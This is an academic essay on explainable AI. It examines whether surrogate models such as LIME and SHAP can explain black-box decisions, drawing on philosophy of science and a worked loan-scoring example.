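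The lender's formula is also easier to approximate with a linear surrogate than many real models are, because changing one input alone has a steady effect. Mittelstadt and colleagues give an example where the effect is not steady. Someone who believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee will probably not change her mind if told that it has three wings, since it may have lost one. If told that it has two, she may decide that it is a fly. A single weight for "number of wings" cannot describe both reactions. In practice, errors can be substantial even near the case being explained. Sullivan reports tests in which the most accurate feature-attribution method only approached 85% agreement with the black-box model, and LIME often scored lower.

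### Choices that the fitting requires

Anyone who builds a surrogate must make several decisions that the black-box model does not settle, including how to describe the inputs. The linear surrogate above treats income and debt as quantities, but LIME as Ribeiro and colleagues published it treats each feature as either on or off. Turning a feature off means deleting a word from a text or greying out a patch of an image. This limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the colour is everywhere. They also cap the number of words or patches in the explanation. According to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), LIME's software also sorts the values of each feature into bands by default before fitting the surrogate.

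For a loan, "off" has to mean some other valid value, so the developer needs a comparison person. Take someone with an income of 1 and a debt of 3. Switching each input between her value and the applicant's gives four cases, with these scores in the lender's model:

| | Debt of 3 (comparison person) | Debt of 2 (applicant) |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 1 (comparison person) | 1 | 2 |
| Income of 3 (applicant) | 3 | 6 |

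A linear formula with two on/off variables cannot match all four scores, because the applicant's income adds 2 points at the higher debt and 4 points at the lower, so someone must decide which cases matter most. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT (which traces contributions back through a neural network's layers) by how this decision is made in each.

LIME gives each case the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the applicant and σ is a width that the user sets. If D² is the number of inputs switched off and σ is 1, the applicant's own case has a weight of 1, the two cases with one input off have weights of about 0.37, and the comparison person has a weight of about 0.14. The best-fitting formula with a constant term assigns about 3.5 points to income and about 2.5 to debt.

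As Mittelstadt and colleagues describe it, DeepLIFT uses only the cases that differ from the applicant in a single feature. Switching off her income lowers the score from 6 to 2, and switching off her debt lowers it from 6 to 3, so income gets 4 points and debt gets 3. These add up to 7, although the two people's scores differ by only 5.

SHAP shares out exactly that difference. It uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The contribution of input i is

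φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of inputs and S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i. The score v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison person's. With two inputs, the fraction is always ½. Income gets ½ × (3 − 1) + ½ × (6 − 2) = 3 points, and debt gets ½ × (2 − 1) + ½ × (6 − 3) = 2.

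Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting a linear surrogate with particular weights gives the same values as the formula, although the formula itself looks less like a model. In the loan case, the surrogate starts from the comparison person's score of 1, adds 3 for the applicant's income and adds 2 for her debt. It matches the lender's model for both people, but it gives 4 instead of 3 for the applicant's income with the comparison person's higher debt, and 3 instead of 2 for the applicant's debt with the comparison person's lower income.

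In their text, Mittelstadt and colleagues describe SHAP as weighting all the cases uniformly, which is not right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out the weight for a case with k of d inputs switched on:

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from d. With ten inputs, a case with one input on counts 70 times as much as a case with five on. When every input is on or every input is off, the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match those two cases exactly. The mistake does not damage the argument, because its point is that the methods embody different assumptions about which cases matter, and that nobody can say in advance which assumption is better.

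All three weightings rank income above debt here. LIME's figures approach 4 and 3 as its width shrinks, and 3 and 2 as it grows. Changing the comparison person has a much larger effect. If she has an income of 4 and no debt, her score is 16. The applicant's income with that person's debt scores 12, and the applicant's debt with that person's income scores 8. SHAP's values are then

income: ½ × (12 − 16) + ½ × (6 − 8) = −3,

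debt: ½ × (8 − 16) + ½ × (6 − 12) = −7.

These add up to −10, the difference between 6 and 16. Income matters more than debt when the applicant is compared with the poorer person, and both count in her favour. When she is compared with the richer person, debt matters more than twice as much as income, and both count against her. The lender's model and the applicant's figures are the same in both calculations.

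The two results don't contradict each other, because each comparison person is a different foil. But a reader who sees only "income −3, debt −7" can't tell which foil was used. The choice of baseline isn't settled by mathematics either. Developers often justify Shapley values by a theorem that no other way of dividing the credit satisfies certain reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) reply in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the uniqueness is meaningless, because the idea can be applied to a model in many ways that give very different results. Some versions assign credit to inputs that the model never uses. The version in the loan calculation, with a single comparison person, avoids that fault, and they proved a separate uniqueness result for it, but somebody still has to choose the person.

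Common default baselines also have side effects. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that when the baseline is an average person, a feature gets a value of zero whenever the individual is average on it. An applicant with an average income would be told that income contributed nothing, even if the model depended heavily on it. On real German credit data, *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) found that results from baselines of zero or the average usually conflicted with those from every other method in the comparison. The paper was promoting its own way of choosing baselines, but the conflict between defaults is a problem whichever default is best.

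Image methods also require a choice about what "off" means. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that if it means grey, grey pixels seem to have no effect. If it means a blurred copy of the picture, which keeps the colours, the network seems to ignore colour and use only fine texture. Scientists make comparable choices whenever they build a model, and they normally report them. A borrower who receives two numbers without the baseline, the width or the weighting has less information than a scientist would expect from a colleague.

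### How much of the field the argument covers

Mittelstadt and colleagues do not count the methods their argument covers, and their wording varies from the "vast majority" of work in explainable AI at the start of the paper to "a significant amount" of the community later and "many approaches" by the end. They also exclude some methods from the argument. A counterfactual explanation is an exact statement about the black-box model, so it has no fidelity to measure and no domain over which it gradually fails. The same is true of explanations by example, in which the lender would show the applicant the past cases that the model treats as most similar to hers. Those cases may be unhelpful, but they are actual records rather than approximations.

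In another direction, the argument covers more than it first seems to. Gradient methods don't appear to build a surrogate at all. They calculate how fast the output changes as each input changes, which for the refused applicant gives 2 for income and −3 for debt. Han and colleagues showed that such methods also fit a simple model to the black-box model. They define local function approximation as choosing

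g* = the g that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ],

where f is the black-box model, x₀ is the case, ξ is a random change to it, ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g, and E is the average over the random changes. By choosing the changes and the mismatch differently, they recovered eight popular methods, including LIME, SHAP's regression version and four gradient methods. A plain gradient is the limit as the changes become vanishingly small.

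They also compared each method's existing software with their own reconstruction of it on 100 test cases. For a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics, the two versions gave very similar explanations. In a further test, they altered the features that each method had rated least important and measured how much the output changed. LIME and SHAP did best when the alteration set those features to zero, while two gradient methods did best when it added small random noise. So each group performed well on the kind of change it had been fitted to, as one would expect of approximations with different domains.

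The proof has exceptions. Mittelstadt and colleagues' 2019 paper uses DeepLIFT as one of its three illustrations of linear approximation, but according to Han and colleagues, DeepLIFT does not approximate the model's function, because two networks that return identical outputs for every input can receive different DeepLIFT attributions. Grad-CAM, a popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a network, also falls outside the definition. Han and colleagues class it among methods whose attributions do not depend on the model in the right way. The argument does not apply to such methods, but only because they do worse than a surrogate, and nothing suggests that they produce good everyday explanations either.

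Research on the inside of networks fits the argument less well. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) reviews nine papers that try to match a network's internal representations to concepts people understand, such as "striped". Only two of the nine built a simplified model of the network's decisions, one with a decision tree and the other with logical rules. Five mentioned Grad-CAM, one mentioned LIME and none mentioned SHAP. The sample is small and the search terms favoured work on concepts, so the review is weak evidence about the field as a whole. It does show that by 2021 "simplified approximation of the decision function" was a poor description of one line of research.

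The argument is therefore strongest for surrogates and most feature attributions. This narrower claim still matters because these include the methods that lenders and developers are most likely to have heard of. Nobody in this dispute has supplied the count needed to support "the vast majority".

### A target whose parameters anyone can read

Physicists approximate nature because they have no list of its rules, whereas a lender with a neural network has every weight in a file. This difference might seem to undermine the comparison with scientific models, since it is unclear why anyone would need an approximate theory of something people built and can inspect completely.

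Mittelstadt and colleagues' remark about subatomic particles suggests a reply. A complete description is no use to someone who cannot follow it, whether it lists particles or a billion weights. Engineers also approximate things they built. They often replace a slow computer simulation with a faster surrogate, although they can read the simulation's code. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns these engineers that an explanation drawn from the surrogate describes the surrogate, and is meaningful only where the surrogate is accurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues give much the same warning to explainable AI.

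The difference does weaken Box's maxim, because some models of a black-box model are not wrong. Adding one term to the loan surrogate made it perfect, and Han and colleagues show that when the black-box model is simple enough, a suitable method can recover it exactly. In their tests on linear models, where the right answer is known, two gradient methods returned the true weights, but LIME and SHAP returned each weight multiplied by the person's value for that feature. Suppose the lender's formula were 2 × income − 3 × debt, and the applicant had an income of 3 and a debt of 2. LIME and SHAP would return 6 for income and −6 for debt, and she might wrongly conclude that the model treats a euro of income and a euro of debt as equally important. The inaccuracy here comes from the method, not from the complexity of the target.

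Testing is also much easier than in physics. Anyone with access to the lender's model can enter an income of 6 and a debt of 3 and immediately get an exact answer, without instruments or measurement error. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 that software could estimate a surrogate's accuracy on the cases the software generates and show the result to the user. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) goes further and adopts a standard from the philosophy of science called empirical adequacy, which requires a surrogate to agree with every observation of the black-box model so far but doesn't cover untried cases. The applicant's linear surrogate would fail this standard as soon as someone tried her new job and larger debt, and its builder would have to revise it.

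Tests cannot cover every case, because a model with only 30 yes/no inputs has more than a billion of them. The applicant usually cannot run tests, since the lender controls access to the model. The comparison with science still holds despite the objection, but a lender who hands out a surrogate has more responsibility than a physicist to find and report failures. The lender could find many of them in an afternoon, whereas a physicist may not know where a new theory fails until someone does a difficult experiment.

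## Whether a false model can explain

A surrogate that people can read will usually be wrong about some inputs, and whoever provides it should find out which. But some critics think a false model of a black-box model does not explain it at all, however carefully its maker describes the errors.

### Rudin's charge

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". A surrogate that matched the black-box model perfectly could replace it, so if the black-box model is still needed, the surrogate must be wrong somewhere. She adds that a surrogate that agrees with the black-box model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that people who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them.

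How much this matters depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. For example, 40 loan applicants could cover every combination of a whole-number income from 1 to 8 and debt from 0 to 4, in units of €10,000. The linear surrogate for the refused applicant, 2 × income − 3 × debt + 6, gives the same decision as the lender's model for 35 of them, or 87.5%. It approves the other five, whom the lender's model refuses. Four of these five owe at least €30,000 and earn at least €60,000, and none owes €10,000 or €20,000. A borrower who knows only the 87.5% figure has good reason to be wary, but one who owes €20,000 and knows the pattern can rely on the surrogate's decision.

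Rudin thinks a more important problem is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. In her example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. The linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model can attribute an effect of age to race, and COMPAS may not use race at all.

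Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can hide a problem in the black-box model when features are correlated, as Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani point out in *How do I fool you?* (2019). Suppose every applicant who rents their home owes €30,000 and every other applicant owes nothing. A surrogate could then match every decision by using renting in place of debt, although the lender's model has no information about housing.

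Rudin also complains that explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a network's output. She shows two for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. They show which parts of the photograph the network used but not how it used them. She suggests calling them "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The new name would suit the loan surrogate, but it would not settle whether a person can understand a decision by using a surrogate.

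### Readable models from the start

Rudin proposes building readable models instead. Her main example is a set of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from data on defendants in Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They are about as accurate on those data as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. Rudin adds that if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error.

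This example supports Rudin's case less than it seems to, because secrecy is the main reason people cannot follow COMPAS. She notes that experts designed it without machine learning and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. A 2018 competition using data from the credit-scoring company FICO is closer to the loan case. The organisers asked entrants to build a black-box model that predicts defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models performed just as well, and a team that included her won a prize with one.

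Rudin also gives a reason to expect more such cases. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that predict almost equally well. She calls these models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. Rudin presents this as a theory that still needs support, and she accepts that finding the readable model can be computationally very hard.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black-box model if an equally accurate readable model exists. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her co-authors would require the user to prove that no such readable model exists. They expect that black-box models would then rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions. That is unsurprising, since such a proof is hard to give. A weaker proposal in the 2018 paper would only require organisations to report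 how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

For a loan model with two inputs, Rudin's advice is hard to fault. Images are a harder case, though her colleagues have built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It was about as accurate as the network it was based on. A viewer can see which parts it matched, but cannot tell from the pictures what the network has learned to count as similar. Where readable models are less accurate or do not exist, people still need to know what they can learn from a surrogate.

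### The rationalization objection

Boris Babic and colleagues, writing about medical AI in 2021, called explanation methods "fool's gold". They argued that these methods produce rationalizations after the fact, which give people "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand a model better. Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and reconstructs it as an argument with three premises:

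1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the black-box model.
2. A surrogate is not perfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives different outputs.
3. If an explanation has both of these features, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

The conclusion is that surrogates do not provide significant understanding, meaning enough to serve the purposes people use them for. This is weaker than Babic and colleagues' claim that the understanding is fake. Fleisher chose the weaker version because it is easier to defend and would still be a problem for explanation methods.

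The loan surrogate satisfies the first two premises. It adds separate contributions from income and debt, whereas the lender's model multiplies, and it wrongly approves the applicant if she doubles her income and borrows another €10,000. Fleisher accepts both premises for surrogates in general, since people build surrogates to be simpler than the original. He rejects the third because scientists understand a great deal through models that also work differently from their targets and sometimes give wrong answers.

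Fleisher relies on an account of understanding adapted mainly from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. A person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it, which means she accepts the explanation and can use the information in it. That information is about causal patterns, which are regularities in how changing one thing changes another. The refused applicant meets this standard if she can work out from the surrogate that an extra €10,000 of income would get her the loan. Fleisher claims only that meeting this standard is sufficient for understanding. Some philosophers would not accept this account as it stands, because they hold that whatever explains must be true, a requirement called factivity.

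### Gases and bats

Fleisher's first example of a useful falsehood is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. Physicists can derive the law by treating molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No real molecules are like this. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

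(P + an²/V²) × (V − nb) = nRT.

The number a allows for attraction between molecules and b for the space they take up. With textbook values for carbon dioxide at 25°C, the two equations differ by less than half a per cent for one mole of gas in 24.8 litres. If the same gas is squeezed into half a litre, the ideal law gives a pressure of about 50 bar and the corrected equation about 40. Physicists know roughly where the ideal law stops working, and students who learn the law come to understand something about gases.

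Fleisher takes another example from Potochnik, about vampire bats. These bats need to feed every night, and one that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. It is puzzling that natural selection has not favoured bats that keep their food. In 1984 the biologist Gerald Wilkinson used a model called the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players meet repeatedly and choose each time whether to help. Suppose a bat loses 1 unit by giving a meal and gains 3 by receiving one when hungry. Two bats that give each other five meals each end up 10 units better off than if they had never shared. A bat that takes a meal and never gives one back gains only 3 units, because its partner then stops helping.

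The model is false in far more drastic ways than the gas law. It assumes that bats interact only in pairs, that they reproduce asexually and that there are infinitely many of them. The last two assumptions ensure that a successful trait spreads exactly in proportion to its success, unaffected by genetic mixing or the chance variation found in small populations. Potochnik thinks the model needs these false assumptions because they let biologists isolate the effect of reciprocity.

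### Three signs of a useful idealisation

A false statement in a model may be a useful idealisation or just a mistake. Fleisher describes three benefits of idealisations and treats the presence of these benefits as evidence that a falsehood is useful. He illustrates each benefit with LIME.

An idealisation can make a model simple enough to follow. LIME, for example, produces linear formulas that a person could work out by hand, and it can display them as a bar chart. Fleisher admits that simplicity alone is weak evidence for a model, since anybody can invent a simple model that is plainly false. Simplicity counts in a model's favour only if the model also fits the observations, makes useful predictions and has the other virtues of a good theory.

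A false model can flag what makes no difference. The ideal gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, which physicists take as a signal that attraction hardly matters under ordinary conditions. LIME similarly greys out the parts of a picture that did not affect the label. Ribeiro and colleagues described a network that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME greyed out the animals and left the snow, which revealed that the network was recognising wolves by the background in its training pictures.

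Flagging works only if the reader knows what a zero means. In the gas law, it means that physicists have checked the effect and found it small. In a LIME explanation, it may mean that the feature has little effect, or only that the user capped the number of features to display. A zero can also be correct but misleading. Another applicant earns €30,000 and owes €40,000, so her score is 3 × (4 − 4) = 0. A surrogate fitted very close to her case gives income a weight of exactly zero, because with that much debt her score stays at zero whatever she earns. According to the surrogate, she has to pay off about €26,700 to get the loan. In fact, paying off €20,000 would be enough if she also earned €10,000 more.

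**Isolating one causal pattern.** The bat model leaves out factors that affect evolution so that one pattern stands out. LIME leaves out the effects of large changes, even though they may be real. Fleisher defends this by considering what recipients want. It is more useful for a loan applicant to learn that slightly more income would change the decision than that a drastically different borrowing history would. This is a good reason to focus on small changes for the applicant who needs an extra €10,000 a year, but not for the one who owes €40,000, since no small change would get her a loan.

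Fleisher concludes that the third premise is false, because the features it treats as faults can make understanding more likely. But the premise is only that surrogates with these features *probably* fail to provide enough understanding, and a few successes cannot refute that. Fleisher himself leaves open whether successful uses of explanation methods are rare at present. If they are, the premise could be true of today's methods, though not because falsehood rules out understanding. He does establish that there is no reason in principle to give up on surrogates. People still have to test whether a particular surrogate helps anyone understand a model, as Fleisher accepts when he says that they should judge surrogates by the same standards as scientific models.

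### Sullivan's test for idealisations

Scientists sometimes idealise badly. Sullivan gives the example of a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it. Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only that methods like LIME are meant to idealise in a respectable way, not that they do.

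Her framework for telling the difference, SIDEs, has five items. The *purpose* is what the explanation is for in a particular setting. The *practice* is the kind of idealisation the method uses and the justification for using it. The *ideals* are the values behind the practice, and the *rules* turn those values into tests. The fifth item is what users are shown. An idealisation succeeds if it meets the standard for every item and the items fit together.

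LIME's goal of establishing trust poses a difficulty from the start, because trust can mean different things. Patients often trust a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, but in other settings people trust a decision only when they know the reasons. Sullivan's working hypothesis for the practice of explaining models is the philosopher Michael Strevens's account of minimalist idealisation. On this account, a modeller may distort only what makes no difference to the result, and should aim for simplicity and try to find what does make a difference. People who use the ideal gas law usually know enough physics to see where it is false, but borrowers who are shown a surrogate model rarely know where it is false.

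Sullivan suggests three possible rules. Let b be the black-box model and e the surrogate. The strictest rule for outputs, which she calls map, requires that

b(x) = e(x) for every input x.

The loan surrogate fails this test because it gives the wrong decision for five of the 40 applicants. Map also doesn't restrict which features the surrogate uses, so a surrogate that used renting instead of debt could pass.

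Her second rule, elimination, deals with the features. Let X be all the features of a case and I the ones that the surrogate marks as irrelevant. The rule requires that

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every group Y taken from I.

Removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features must leave the decision unchanged. The surrogate for the applicant who owes €40,000 passes this test, because the lender would refuse her at any income. It correctly explains why she was refused, though it is a poor guide to what she should do next. This supports Sullivan's view that evaluation should begin with the purpose.

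Elimination still requires someone to decide what "removing" a feature means. Suppose the explanation given to the original applicant, who earns €30,000 and owes €20,000, is that only her debt mattered. If the tester replaces her income with €10,000, she scores 2, the lender still refuses her and the explanation passes the test. If the tester uses €50,000 instead, she scores 10, the lender approves her and the explanation fails.

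The third rule relaxes either of the others by requiring only that it hold with a probability above some threshold t. If the 40 applicants are equally likely, the loan surrogate passes the relaxed version of map at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Sullivan thinks a probabilistic rule may suit a developer looking for faults. A person who wants the actual reason for a decision may not be satisfied with the most probable one.

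### Why current methods risk failing

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP fail the map test, citing the tests in which even the best feature-attribution method only approached 85% agreement. She takes the figure from a 2019 paper by Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, which proposed describing a model's behaviour separately in different regions of its inputs. Agreement varies with the model and the data, so a 2019 figure doesn't show how faithful a particular surrogate is today. Sullivan's objection doesn't depend on the exact number, because she suspects that even 80% is too low to show that a surrogate identifies what caused the decisions.

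She knows of no experiment that directly tests the elimination rule, and her evidence comes from attempts to deceive the methods. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that LIME and SHAP can miss a model's most important feature if the model is built to deceive them. Their model used one rule for realistic cases and a harmless one for the artificial variants that these methods generate, so the explanations described the harmless rule. Other researchers found that small changes to an input could greatly alter its explanation. These results show that the methods can fail elimination, but not how often they do so when nobody is trying to deceive them.

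Counterfactual explanations are exactly true of the black-box model, but Sullivan argues that they also idealise, since a program has to pick a few alternatives from a great many and treat the rest as less relevant. They can mislead when the same explanation is used for different purposes. Suppose a lender's model refused someone mainly because of her race. An explanation of the decision has to mention race, but advice on how to get a loan next time has to leave it out because she cannot change it. That advice is legitimate, but it misleads her if the lender presents it as the reason for the refusal.

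The two purposes also require different kinds of accuracy. An explanation of the decision only has to be accurate about the model, but advice has to be accurate about the applicant's life, where a higher income may come with a larger debt. Accurate advice would require a model of how income, debt and the other features affect one another in the world. Sullivan cites a review by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, which found that most work on such advice does not attempt this. She adds that researchers often evaluate advice by testing whether people understand the model's decisions, when they should test whether people can follow the advice.

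Sullivan's conclusion that explanation methods widely fail assumes that they are meant to produce minimalist idealisations. She notes that they might be doing something new. Scientific idealisations often move from particular cases to general patterns, whereas LIME distorts a model's general behaviour to describe one case. But she warns against defending a method just by inventing a new category for it, because the new practice would also need a justification.

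### Convenience or understanding

Fleisher and Sullivan both assume that a falsehood can contribute to understanding. Sullivan had been more sceptical in a 2019 paper with the philosopher Kareem Khalifa, which argued that the false parts of an idealised model bring only convenience and that any understanding comes from its true parts.

The ideal gas law shows what they mean. As Sullivan explains in her later paper, physicists can derive a more accurate law, the virial equation, and make it as precise as they like by adding terms for the interactions between molecules. At low pressure and high temperature, these terms become negligible. A physicist can therefore learn from the accurate equation that interactions hardly matter, without assuming that there are none. The ideal law only makes this quicker to see. Sullivan gives the falsehood more credit in that paper, saying that it separates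 what matters from what does not in a way that the accurate law fails to.

In the loan example, the sceptical view seems right. The surrogate differs from the lender's formula by one missing term, which matters only when income and debt both change. The applicant can correctly infer from the surrogate that €10,000 more income adds 2 points at her present debt. Leaving the term out makes the arithmetic easier but doesn't help her understand the lender's model any better. If she doesn't know the term is missing, she may also take out a loan that leads the lender to reject her.

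Surrogates can still be useful. Nobody can read an accurate account of a network with billions of weights, so a convenient falsehood may be the only practical way to reach the truths. But if only the true parts provide understanding, the recipient needs to know which parts are true. Fleisher comes close to this view when he discusses justification. He says that if a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low, that must be what drove the decision, or the lender has failed to respect her right to an explanation.

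### Methods that contradict one another

If several explanation methods gave the same account of a decision, people would have some reason to trust that account. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) investigated how often the methods agree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 22 of whom almost always used more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one said they had often run into disagreements. Most were concerned when the methods chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the numbers measure different things. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against the same refusal.

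The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on models trained on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. A stricter one, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both explanations.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, which had 20 features, compared with seven in the COMPAS data. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of a photograph, with a feature agreement of 0.95. But when two of the gradient methods ranked individual pixels,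 their rankings had a correlation of only 0.001.

These scores are easier to interpret when compared with chance. On the COMPAS data, the researchers compared the top five of seven features. Two random lists of five would share 3.6 features on average, a feature agreement of 0.71, so even a fairly high score there means little. On the news data, they compared the top 11 words in articles averaging about 44 words. Random rankings would give a rank agreement of about 0.02, so a score of 0.1 is poor but better than guessing.

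Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people from universities and industry to compare pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. In 68% of their responses, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked pairs with various levels of agreement, so this figure does not estimate how common disagreement is. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and one of the gradient methods only 7% of the time. They often said they chose a method because it had better theory behind it, was more recent, or gave an explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky, since someone who expects a model to be fair may reject the one explanation that shows it is unfair.

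The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. It covers only the 14 people who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it suggests that these practitioners had no agreed procedure.

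A later paper, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposes training the black-box model in a way that lets developers control how much its explanations disagree. The paper takes no position on whether explanations are valuable in general and treats them as one signal among several for checking a model. This approach could spare developers some confusion, but agreement between explanations is not evidence that either is correct. Two methods can miss the same problem, as LIME and SHAP did in the experiments by Slack and colleagues.

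### Several incompatible models at once

Fleisher acknowledges the disagreement problem and hopes philosophy of science will help with it. One possible answer is that scientists also use models that contradict one another. In Sullivan's example, chemists describe molecules with both valence bond and molecular orbital models, although the two make incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other handles less well. She suggests that developers could use LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together in the same way. This would also make deception harder, since Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME did not work on SHAP, although their attack on SHAP did affect LIME.

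The comparison works well when the methods answer different questions. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, the plain gradient agreed strongly with a smoothed version of itself, and both disagreed strongly with two methods that use the size of each input as well as the slope. The gradient methods show what a small change in an input would do, while the other two show how much each input contributed to the result. A developer can accept both answers, just as she can accept that the Shapley values for income and debt change places when the comparison person changes. She needs each result labelled with the question it answers.

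Using several models works less well when nobody knows which one to use for which purpose. Sullivan says that a set of explanations would need a rule for combining them when they conflict, and that working one out would take a lot of work. She also cites evidence that several explanations can confuse and overload people, so she thinks the approach may be useful only to engineers checking a model.

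The conflicting explanations of the bankruptcy may need a different response. If one implies that deleting the bankruptcy would raise this applicant's score and the other implies that it would lower the score, they cannot both be right, and keeping both would not help anyone. A developer can settle the matter by deleting the bankruptcy from the application and running the model again.

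## Whether a simplified model is an explanation at all

A borrower who knows a surrogate's faults can learn something true from it, but that doesn't make the surrogate an explanation. It may only be a tool for working out an explanation, like a train timetable that a traveller uses to explain why she was late. Whether it is more than that depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers of science have been proposing answers since the 1940s.

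### Four accounts of scientific explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, criticize the field for writing its own definitions of explanation instead of using existing ones. They argue that four existing accounts each apply to neural networks as they would to anything else in science.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the deductive-nomological account of explanation in 1948. On this account, a person explains an event by deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature or resembles one. For example, a person can explain why a steel ball rolls across a table by deducing it from the premises that magnets attract iron and that somebody has put a magnet near the ball.

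Hempel's inductive-statistical account covers explanations in which the law is probabilistic, so the premises make the event likely but not certain. For example, a doctor might explain a patient's breast cancer by citing her BRCA1 mutation and the higher probability of cancer among women who have it.

On Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, explaining an event means tracing the physical processes that led to it and the points where those processes met and changed one another. For example, noise cancellation works because one sound wave meets its inverse.

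On the new mechanist account, a person explains a result by describing, without gaps, the parts of a system and what each part does, so that others can see how the parts regularly produce the result. For example, biologists explain how a cell makes protein by listing the ribosomes, RNA and other molecules involved and the steps in which they bind, move and separate.

Erasmus and colleagues apply all four accounts of explanation to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density. The network agreed with expert radiologists 77% of the time in testing and 90% of the time in a clinic. To explain one classification by deduction, a person would list every connection, every weight and the numbers that encode the image, and then calculate the output. The laws would be the weights, the connections and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class.

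A much smaller network shows what such an explanation looks like. Suppose a second lender uses a network with two units, A and B, between its inputs and its output, and approves anyone who scores at least 4:

A = max(0, income − debt)

B = max(0, debt − 1)

score = 3A − B.

The expression max(0, …) means that a unit outputs 0 when its sum is negative. For the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2, A is 1, B is 1 and the score is 2. The three formulas and the threshold take the place of laws, her income and debt are the particular facts, and her refusal follows from all of these together.

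The list is far longer for a network with millions of weights, but the output still follows from it. Erasmus and colleagues use the term "indefeasibility of explanation" for the idea that added complexity can make an explanation worse or harder to understand, but cannot stop it from being an explanation. They conclude that the supposed trade-off between a model's accuracy and its explainability is really between accuracy and how well people understand the explanation.

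They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people can understand more easily, and they allow the new one to be approximate. By this definition, a surrogate counts as an explanation derived from a fuller one. This is hard to reconcile with the deductive account, which requires true premises. The surrogate from the first loan example, 2 × income − 3 × debt + 6, gives the applicant's score correctly but is false as a statement about all applicants.

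### Páez's reply

The philosopher Andrés Páez thinks the four accounts do not fit. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he argues that it is either trivial or false to say networks are always explainable. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced an output, known or unknown, and false if the claim is that someone can always give a true description of what produced it. Erasmus and colleagues had already dismissed the first reading as irrelevant to what people want from explainable AI, so the dispute is about the second.

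One of Páez's objections to the deductive explanation is that nobody can meaningfully relate a network's weights to its input features, because the effect of each input depends on all the others. This is true of many networks, but it is an objection about understanding, and Erasmus and colleagues already concede it.

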